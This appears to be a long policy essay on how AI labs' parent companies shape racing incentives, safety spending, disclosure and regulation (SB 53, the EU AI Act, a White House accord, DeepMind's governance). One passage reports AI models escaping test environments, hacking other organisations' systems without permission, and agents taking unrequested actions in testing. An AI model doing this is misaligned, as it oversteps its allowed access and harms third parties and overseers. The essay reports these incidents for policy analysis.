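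A larger prize has the opposite effect. If an AI victory would also sell more advertising, phones or cloud computing, the parent has more to win than a stand-alone lab. Raising *p* to 0.75 lifts the hurdle to 12%, an increase far larger than the reduction from patience. In Gan's own test of that value, labs put as much computing power into research as the model allowed, and the chance of catastrophe rose from 75% to 81%. But moving *p* from 0.5 to 0.75 means tripling the prize, so the parent's other products would have to gain twice as much from the victory as the lab does. That may be realistic for Alphabet, if AI determines who keeps the search business, but it is hard to imagine for SpaceX's rockets.

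The parent's existing business can also make its lab more careful. Suppose the business is worth as much as everything the lab would keep without the prize, and a rival's victory couldn't take it away. A catastrophe would still destroy the business, so the parent has more reason to avoid one, and the hurdle falls to 5.75%. Once ChatGPT appeared, Google's search business was no longer safe from a rival's victory.

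*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that having more to lose makes a lab more cautious. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whichever of them deploys first, so the size of the harm doesn't affect when they deploy. A parent's wealth therefore slows nobody down. The disagreement is over whether one lab's restraint makes the world noticeably safer. A rich parent has a selfish reason to wait if it does, as Gan assumes, but much less reason if a careless rival would cause the same disaster a month later.

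The last row of the table may matter most. If a parent keeps a third lab in a race that would otherwise have two, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 8.25%. That increase is more than four times the reduction from perfect patience. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two labs and 75% with three. For those figures, Gan assumes that the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

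A rich parent could also tell its lab to slow down alone. If one of Gan's three labs adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it falls to 6% if all three slow down. A parent can pay for its lab to wait, but most of the benefit depends on whether its rivals slow down too.

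None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *k* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. That choice fixes only the product of *k* and *p*, so the 0.5 is an assumption too.

Whether patience or the prize matters more also depends on how dangerous the race is. In Gan's alternative case, where full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle is about 1.7%, and discounting accounts for 0.75 percentage points of it. Patience matters more in this case, since perfect patience would lower the hurdle to about 1.0%, while a prize share of 0.75 would raise it to about 2.2%. The claim that a parent's patience hardly matters holds only if the race is very dangerous, when labs would most need to be patient.

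A bigger problem for judging parents is that no lab in the model can run out of money or leave the race. Labs also can't change their safety effort, and customer revenue doesn't affect their choices. Comparing a two-lab race with a three-lab race only roughly represents a parent rescuing a struggling lab.

### Cheaper computing power

Parent companies often supply their labs with computing power as well as cash. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which helps them win. The paper mainly considers governments and cloud companies that set prices, but a parent that supplies computing power below the market price has the same effect on its lab.

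Cheaper computing for every lab can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder it is to make better models safe. Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and every lab gets four times as much and divides it as before. Performance doubles, and the extra safety work would double the odds of avoiding a disaster if the models were no harder to make safe. If a model that performs twice as well is four times as hard to make safe, the odds fall to half their original level. If it is only 1.4 times as hard, they rise by about 40%.

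Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes identical labs less safe when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. *θ* measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves, while *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power. Nobody knows these values for the most dangerous abilities. For everyday problems such as offensive answers, *θ* may well be low, because customers want models that are both capable and well behaved.

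When only one lab gets cheap computing power, a small subsidy can make the race more dangerous because the lab spends much of it on performance. But a large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the favoured lab can spend its computing power on safety instead.

That result would be a strong argument for a very rich parent, but it depends on the lab wanting only to win. Jensen and colleagues note that it isn't strictly true if better performance is valuable in itself, as it surely is to a company that sells AI services. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX are also all spending at the same time. Their subsidies partly cancel out and leave no lab with an overwhelming lead, so the effect is more like cheaper computing for everyone.

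The effect of a subsidy also depends on how seriously the subsidized lab takes safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one lab believes safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, helping the more worried lab is better than helping the rival. But helping the more worried lab can backfire when the difference in beliefs is small, or when the labs disagree about how bad a disaster would be. The less worried lab cuts back on safety to keep up, and the other may not be able to offset the added risk.

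A parent company funds a lab because it owns the lab, regardless of how careful the lab is. If xAI's poor safety scores reflect a belief that safety is easy, SpaceX's support could be the kind of subsidy that is harmful in Jensen and colleagues' model. But Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, not by proving them, and labs in the model can't enter or leave the race.

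### More money or more labs?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to answering whether a parent's money speeds up the race. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model.

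A parent's money can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are racing. When there are only a few, each expects to benefit from AGI, and extra resources can improve safety because firms spend part of them on it. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they would be better off if nobody built AGI, and extra resources raise the risk of disaster. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda on why these firms don't stop. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they lose little by staying in and might win.

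Dividing the same total resources among more firms also increases speed and danger, so it is more serious for a parent to keep an extra lab running than to give an existing lab a bigger budget. If the extra lab takes the industry past the critical number of labs, the money that other parents give their labs also starts to do harm. Nobody knows the critical number, or whether the industry has already passed it.

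Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a lab that slows down alone. In their model, rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. Gan finds that a small slowdown by one lab can make rivals speed up if the prize is modest compared with what each lab keeps anyway. A rich parent can afford to keep a promise of caution for years, but the weakened pause pledges at Google DeepMind and Meta suggest that having the money is not enough to make the promise credible.

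### Can labs wait for each other?

These models mostly treat the race as a single decision, but real labs watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily in the background, and danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it.

If that danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold themselves to the speed at which safety research advances, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*. In between, either outcome is possible. Pacing is easier to sustain when firms care more about the future. This supports the idea that patient money helps, and a small increase in patience could matter a great deal if it moved the firms from racing to pacing.

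In the model, the leading firm may pause to wait for safety research, but the trailing firm always races. The pause ends when either safety research or the trailing firm catches up. A parent could therefore shorten the pause by funding a trailing lab that would otherwise have run out of money. The model doesn't include this possibility because neither firm pays directly for development.

Secrecy makes pacing harder too. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm hides its newest models until it deploys them, delaying deployment lets it build a bigger lead before its rival can react. A stand-alone lab usually has to sell a new model fairly soon to pay for it, while a parent can fund one that stays inside the company for months. The lab could use the extra time for testing, but a rival can't easily tell careful testing from a secret attempt to get ahead.

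*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals do. If they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. In an ordinary war of attrition over a market, the richer firm can hold out longer. A parent's money can ensure that a lab never has to stop for lack of cash, though it can't protect the lab from a disaster that destroys everyone's profits. Two labs with rich parents could therefore keep racing longer than two stand-alone labs.

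### When competition helps safety

Competition can encourage some kinds of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits.

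A lab that supplies a model to agencies may spend too little on preventing errors, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. A parent could reduce this problem by owning both the lab and the businesses that use its models. When Google DeepMind prevents an error in Google's search engine, Alphabet gets the whole benefit, whereas a stand-alone lab has to bargain with its customers for a share. Tsoy doesn't test this case, but it is probably the best economic argument for having a lab inside a conglomerate. But the argument covers only errors that customers notice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the race models, so both sets of results can be right. A conglomerate's lab might produce a more polite and reliable chatbot while taking larger risks with its next model.

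### What people do when they fall behind

All of these results depend on assumptions about how labs behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed people in a simple race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate reward. Against an opponent who chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe.

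The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points. But winners, and players who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose Safe no more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction. A person's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

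The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. If an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high. The effect in the paper's title was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out how the player had begun the game.

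The effect of falling behind also depended on the player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Across all previous choices combined, players who were behind showed no clear tendency to take more risks. Winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers, though this is partly because Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

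The game's rules may also explain part of the result. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points without risk. A real lab can harm people and face lawsuits from any position in the race, though a trailing lab may still feel it has less to lose than the leader.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that a lagging lab will cut safety because it is behind. Copying matters more, because if the lab cuts safety for any reason, its rivals may do the same. A parent whose money keeps a careless lab in the race could therefore make other labs less safe, even if its own lab never catches up.

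The experiment can't show whether a parent's money would change the lagging lab's own choices, because no player had a parent, could run out of money or could leave. People playing for a few points may also behave differently from executives with billions of dollars at stake. A further version could guarantee an income to some of the players who fall behind and test whether they choose Safe more often. If they did, the struggle to survive would be the main pressure, and a parent could relieve it. Otherwise, the wish to catch up would be enough to make them take risks.

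A conglomerate can also give a lagging lab a way to stop chasing the leader. SpaceX already rents computing power to Anthropic. Renting out more would remove some of the pressure on xAI to catch up, but it would also help one of the leading labs go faster.

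## Can outsiders see and enforce safety commitments inside a conglomerate?

A lab loses little by breaking a safety commitment unless someone outside notices and can penalize it. A parent company affects both what outsiders can see and how much influence they have over the lab.

### What the accounts have to show

American accounting rules leave much of what investors see up to management. A listed firm has to report a line of business as a segment if the business can earn revenue, the firm's chief decision-maker (normally the chief executive) regularly reviews its separate financial results when allocating money, and it is big enough, which usually means at least 10% of the firm's revenue, profits or assets. A research department that sells nothing doesn't have to be a segment, however much it spends.

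Since 2024, firms have also had to publish each segment's significant expenses, but only those for which the chief decision-maker regularly receives figures. Under this rule, which Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* describes, the company now splits its two main segments' costs into employees' pay and everything else. If the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doesn't regularly receive a figure for safety spending, Alphabet doesn't have to publish one.

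Even if he receives one, it may be too small to matter under the rule. Suppose Alphabet employed a thousand safety researchers at $1 million each a year, including computing power (both numbers are invented). They would cost $250 million a quarter, about 0.3% of Alphabet's total costs in the second quarter of 2026.

### Where Alphabet puts Google DeepMind

Alphabet does not report Google DeepMind as a segment. It used to include DeepMind in Other Bets, a collection of smaller businesses such as self-driving cars, but moved it in 2023 to a line now called Alphabet-level activities. In its quarterly report for the three months to June, Alphabet (2026) says this line covers costs that it doesn't charge to any segment. These include pay and computing costs for developing its general AI models, as well as philanthropy, some finance and legal costs, severance pay, and certain fines.

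Alphabet-level activities lost $5.8 billion in that quarter, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. AI may explain little of the $2.4 billion increase, because in the same quarter Alphabet recognized a $2.1 billion award that a Swedish court had made to a shopping-comparison site. The segment note doesn't show which line includes the award. If it is included in Alphabet-level activities, it explains most of the increase, and spending on AI models hardly grew.

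The line also leaves out much of what Alphabet spends on AI. Google Services and Google Cloud bear the cost of running AI products for their own customers. Alphabet breaks down the value of its data centres and equipment only between the United States and the rest of the world, not by segment. That value rose by $77 billion in the first half of 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much of the increase was for training Gemini.

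This arrangement may protect the lab from some pressure to cut costs. Pichai uses the segments' operating profits to allocate resources in the annual plan, and the cost of developing Gemini doesn't reduce any segment's profit. The heads of advertising and cloud computing therefore have less reason to demand cuts at the lab, and the lab has no published profit target of its own. But the cost still reduces Alphabet's total profit, which is the figure stock analysts forecast.

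Outsiders can learn a little more from the accounts of DeepMind's main British company, because British law requires even wholly owned companies to file them. In 2019 the company lost £477 million, and another Alphabet company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, an unusually clear case of a soft budget constraint. In 2020 the British company made a profit of £44 million, but only because its revenue had tripled to £826 million. That revenue came from research for other parts of Alphabet, at prices set within the group, so the profit shows little about whether DeepMind could support itself. The accounts also leave out costs that other Alphabet companies bear, and they don't list safety research separately.

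### Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large parents mix their AI costs with different things.

| Company | Where AI costs appear | What they are mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Alphabet-level activities, Google Services and Google Cloud | Legal costs, philanthropy, advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Mostly the Family of Apps segment | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Microsoft | All three segments | Office software, cloud computing, Windows and games |
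| SpaceX | Its own AI segment | X, Cursor and rented data centres |

None of the four companies reports its safety spending. SpaceX, the only one with a separate AI segment, reveals the most about AI. Microsoft reveals less about its own AI units than about OpenAI, whose losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

Meta reports the results of Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, separately from those of its main business. Investors could follow the segment's losses every quarter, and many complained as these reached about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. Meta doesn't report its AI lab separately, so the lab's costs are combined with those of one of the most profitable businesses in the world. But separate reporting might not change much, since Meta kept funding Reality Labs for years despite the complaints.

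Investors learn a great deal about the size of the AI investment. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's October filing listed $924.4 billion of commitments to buy items such as chips, servers and electricity. But investors would have to judge the safety work from what the company tells them. On an investor call about AI responsibility, Alphabet assured them that "everybody at Google is working on Responsible AI". If so, there is no separate team whose budget an outsider could follow from year to year.

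### A stand-alone lab's accounts

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it listed its shares in November 2026. The company has essentially one business, so its accounts show the lab's losses without mixing them with advertising profits. Investors therefore have a much better starting point for judging whether Anthropic can afford to delay a model than they have for Google DeepMind.

Investors won't necessarily find it easier to learn what Anthropic spends on safety. The rule on significant expenses also applies to companies with a single segment, and there too it covers only what the chief decision-maker regularly receives. A stand-alone lab could report one large figure for research without disclosing how much of it went on testing.

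A leaked version of the prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The warning is useful, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to spending anything, and it also protects the company by making it harder for shareholders to argue later that they weren't told.

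### Who has to be asked for money?

A stand-alone lab regularly needs new money, and outside funders can attach conditions or refuse. A lab funded by its parent company's advertising or satellite internet business has to persuade only the parent. In principle, this removes one group of outsiders who could insist that the lab keep its safety commitments.

Rich parent companies have started raising money from investors too, but they give up very little control in return. In June 2026, Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by selling shares, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. About $19 billion of this came from preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and normally carries no vote. Half of the 86 million ordinary shares it sold, including those that Berkshire Hathaway bought, had no vote either. The other 43 million had one vote each, which gave investors about 0.3% of Alphabet's more than 14 billion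 votes.

Those investors could have refused to buy until Alphabet promised, for example, more safety testing. But Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.8 billion that quarter, so it could have managed with less of their money or waited, which a lab with six months of cash left can't do.

It is much less clear that investors would use such power to make a lab safer. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being candid with it, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. In September 2026 Altman delayed taking OpenAI public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. xAI depended on outside lenders and investors in 2025, but this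 did not lead it to build more than a tiny safety team.

### Founders' votes

Shareholders who dislike how a parent runs its lab can normally vote for different directors, but at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX they can't win that vote without the founders' support. All three companies have issued shares with extra votes, which let founders keep control after selling most of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of the shares. If he opposed a proposal for independent safety audits, it would fail even if every other shareholder backed it.

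Alphabet's Class B shares have ten votes each and its Class A shares have one. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 837 million Class B shares and 5,822 million Class A shares in January, so Class B carried 59% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B shares, which together give them just over half of all votes. Before SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, and he kept control when SpaceX went public.

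The same three companies have both founder control and cross-subsidy, so the two are easy to confuse, but they block different kinds of pressure. Other shareholders can't remove a founder who holds most of the votes, while outsiders can't easily put pressure on a parent company by withholding money if it has a profitable business. The next table separates the two.

| | Founders control the votes | Founders don't control the votes |
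|---|---|---|
| Another business funds the lab | Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX | Microsoft, Amazon |
| The lab raises its own money | xAI before the merger | OpenAI |

There is little sign that xAI was easier to influence before the merger than after it, as it should have been if cross-subsidy were the main obstacle. If founder control were the main obstacle, shareholders should have more influence over safety at Microsoft and Amazon than at Meta. Shareholders at Microsoft and Amazon have the votes to replace the board, but they have never done so over AI safety, so nobody knows whether they would. Reality Labs probably survived because of both cross-subsidy and founder control, since Meta's founder couldn't have paid for it without the advertising business and might have lost his job as chief executive without his controlling votes.

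Founder control can also help safety. A founder with voting control can delay a dangerous model without worrying that angry shareholders will replace him, although he has the same protection if he wants to release it early.

### What a listed parent has to reveal

Outsiders can arguably hold a large listed parent to its promises more easily than they can a small private lab. A listed company has to tell investors about important risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. Its board includes some independent directors, and hundreds of analysts and journalists read its filings. A private lab also breaks the law if it lies to its investors, but it has fewer of them, and they usually keep what they learn to themselves.

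In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed the personal data of users of its social network, Google+, and its parent, Alphabet, didn't mention the flaw in its next quarterly reports. Shareholders sued when the flaw became public, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle. An AI lab that hid a serious failure in its safety tests could expose its parent to a similar lawsuit.

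The threat of such lawsuits may help explain the warning Rijo found in Alphabet's October filing that its AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for. SpaceX's takeover of xAI also made the lab more visible. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX had to disclose the AI segment's losses, its lawsuits, and the risk from Grok's sexual content, most of which xAI could have kept private.

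But securities law protects investors who lose money, not people harmed by an AI model. Shareholders must show that a statement was false or misleading and that it mattered to the share price. A vague promise to develop AI responsibly is hard to prove false. Cutting a safety team from forty people to twenty would probably not move Alphabet's share price, so Alphabet could keep the cut quiet without misleading investors in the legal sense. The same cut at a small listed lab might be important enough to disclose.

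Stand-alone labs don't always escape scrutiny, either. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were private at the time. Being well known seems to attract scrutiny at least as much as being publicly listed does, and the labs that escape it are mostly small.

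### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to the large companies among them. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also must not make materially false statements about following its framework.

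The law binds the company that trains the model, not its parent. But a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. If affiliates' revenue didn't count, a parent could avoid most of the law by putting its lab in a separate company with almost no revenue. The rule also applies outside formal conglomerates. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so SpaceX's revenue would have counted towards xAI's total even before the two merged.

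The parent's revenue helps determine whether the law applies, but it does not affect the maximum fine, which is $1 million per violation. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Alphabet's third-quarter revenue as $127.58 billion, or about $960,000 a minute over the quarter's 92 days. At that rate, Alphabet takes in enough revenue to cover the maximum fine in just over one minute. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year would need more than 17 hours.

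Prosecutors might find many violations in one case, but fines for even a hundred would cost Alphabet less than two hours' revenue. Bad publicity from a state prosecution would probably hurt it more than the fines.

SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. California could fine Google for breaking a promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but not if Google had deleted the promise first, as it did in September 2025. The law may discourage precise promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

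New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, though a new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, but even $30 million is only about half an hour of Alphabet's revenue.

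### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. It binds the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue of just over $400 billion, its maximum fine would be roughly $12 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

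If a lab is in a separate company, the maximum fine depends heavily on whose turnover counts. SpaceX's 2025 revenue, including xAI's, was $18.7 billion, and 3% of that is about $560 million. If only the AI segment's $3.2 billion counted, the maximum would be less than $100 million. European competition law usually treats a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary as a single *undertaking*, and the AI Act uses that word for most other fines. But its article on general-purpose models mentions only the providers' own turnover. The Commission would probably argue for the larger figure, and SpaceX for the smaller one.

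Actual fines can be far below the legal maximum. Alphabet's October filing includes a charge of $1.0 billion for two fines under another European law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Together, the two fines came to about a fortieth of the maximum for one. Google has appealed against both. According to Rijo, the same filing records a $5.2 billion payment of the fine that the Commission imposed in 2018 over Google's Android phone software. A parent company with good lawyers can keep a fine in the courts for eight years, far longer than any AI model stays in use.

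Suppose that releasing a model early would break the AI Act but earn Alphabet an extra $100 million (an invented figure). A $12 billion fine would make the early release unprofitable if the chance of being fined were above 0.8%. A $300 million fine, a fortieth as large, would do so only if the chance were above a third. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 wouldn't deter the release even if the fine were certain.

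Providers can show they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act. Under the safety chapter, a company must assign responsibility for serious risks at every level up to its board, and give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power.

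This is the closest any of these rules comes to covering safety spending. It doesn't set an amount, and labs send the detailed documents to the Commission's AI Office rather than publishing them. But the office can ask for more information, so its officials may soon be able to find out what a lab spends on safety, even though the parent company's shareholders can't.

### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials may therefore learn more than the public does about how a model behaves, but they won't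 learn from testing the finished model whether the lab had enough time or staff to make it safe.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, whose AI labs are all part of larger firms. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump posted the text, about a page long, on Truth Social.

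The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes and paraphrases most of it. It asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
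2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord has no penalties and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' findings, give the auditors a minimum budget, or delay a model. The accord also doesn't make the labs slow down together, although in Gan's model a joint slowdown matters far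 more than what any one lab does alone.

The fourth layer could still be the most useful for a lab inside a conglomerate, because a board committee can ask for budgets that outsiders never see. But the accord refers only to "the board of directors", and a lab that is a division may have no board of its own.

At Meta, the company that signed is also the listed company that runs the lab, so its directors could form the committee, although Zuckerberg controls enough votes to elect them. Pichai signed for Google, which is a subsidiary of Alphabet. Alphabet's board has the independent directors and approves the group's spending, so a committee there would have more power than one at Google or at the lab. But it would have to oversee AI alongside advertising, antitrust cases and self-driving cars.

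xAI is the hardest case, because its only shareholder, SpaceX, can appoint and remove its directors. Stock-exchange rules on independent directors apply to SpaceX but not to xAI. A committee at xAI might therefore consist of people whom the parent could dismiss the next day. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary are generally expected to run it in the parent's interest, so even a conscientious committee might struggle to put safety ahead of SpaceX's profits.

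A committee at SpaceX would be better placed, since the parent's board can change the lab's budget and launch dates. But Musk's votes would elect its members too. American stock exchanges also don't require most directors to be independent at companies where one person holds more than half the votes, though they still require an independent audit committee. SpaceX could give that committee the job, but Musk signed the accord as the head of xAI, and it doesn't mention parent companies.

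## Can a lab's safety decisions be kept out of the parent's reach?

A parent that appoints a safety committee, such as the board committee in the White House accord, can usually dismiss it too. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get Google to agree to a more durable safeguard. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had such a safeguard in a contract, and British law provides a version of it for the retail arms of the largest banks.

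### DeepMind's attempt

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent misuse of the lab's technology. Neither company announced the agreement, which became public through a leak. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that DeepMind chose Google partly because of the board, even though other buyers had offered better financial terms. Tallinn hadn't seen the details of the negotiations, however.

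Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed but did not say who sat on it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in 2016 that the board had met and was mostly educating its members. Another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said it dealt with artificial general intelligence, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. The board is not known to have blocked or changed anything.

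DeepMind's health unit had a much more open arrangement. In 2016 it brought in nine outside reviewers, who had their own budget, signed no confidentiality agreements and published an annual report that the unit couldn't edit. They hired a security firm to examine the unit's hospital app and published all its findings, including a few minor failings. Huppert, who chaired the panel, recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that it ended after two and a half years, when a reorganisation moved the unit's applied work to Google Health and its research back to the main lab. Dissolving the unit ended the review without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers, and neither Google Health nor the main lab adopted an equivalent.

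The founders also wanted a separate legal structure for the whole lab. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about it. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, one of the founders' ideas was a structure used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis reportedly told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead. Google reportedly ended the talks because it thought non-profit status made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

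Those details come from unnamed sources. On the record, a DeepMind spokesperson said only that the lab had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and that it had operational autonomy. The statement confirms the talks, but not what DeepMind asked for or why it didn't get it.

If the reported reason is accurate, cross-subsidy somewhat weakened DeepMind's bargaining position, because the losses Alphabet had covered gave Google an argument for keeping control. DeepMind's position had been strongest before the sale, when it could still choose another buyer. It needed to obtain protection then that would be enforceable later, but an unpublished promise of a board with unknown members was unenforceable.

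The next step is much better documented. On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). In a note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis wrote that the lab needed to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. He announced a new board to oversee scientific research, but didn't mention the ethics board. By early 2025 the lab was describing an internal review council co-chaired by two of its own executives (Google DeepMind, *Responsibility & Safety*).

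### Ben & Jerry's and its two owners

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board authority to protect the brand and its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop doing business in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the deal, as Fortune (2022) reported. The two sides settled in December 2022, and the ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank.

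Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of silencing the company's attempts to speak on political issues. The board has since widened the case, alleging that Unilever forced out Ben & Jerry's chief executive and chair in a "coordinated effort" to strip the board of its powers, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever says the contract allowed what it did.

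In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake (Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026)). The spin-off made Magnum the new parent of Ben & Jerry's. That same month Magnum removed the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and set term limits that forced out two more directors. It told another three to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", or leave (Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025)).

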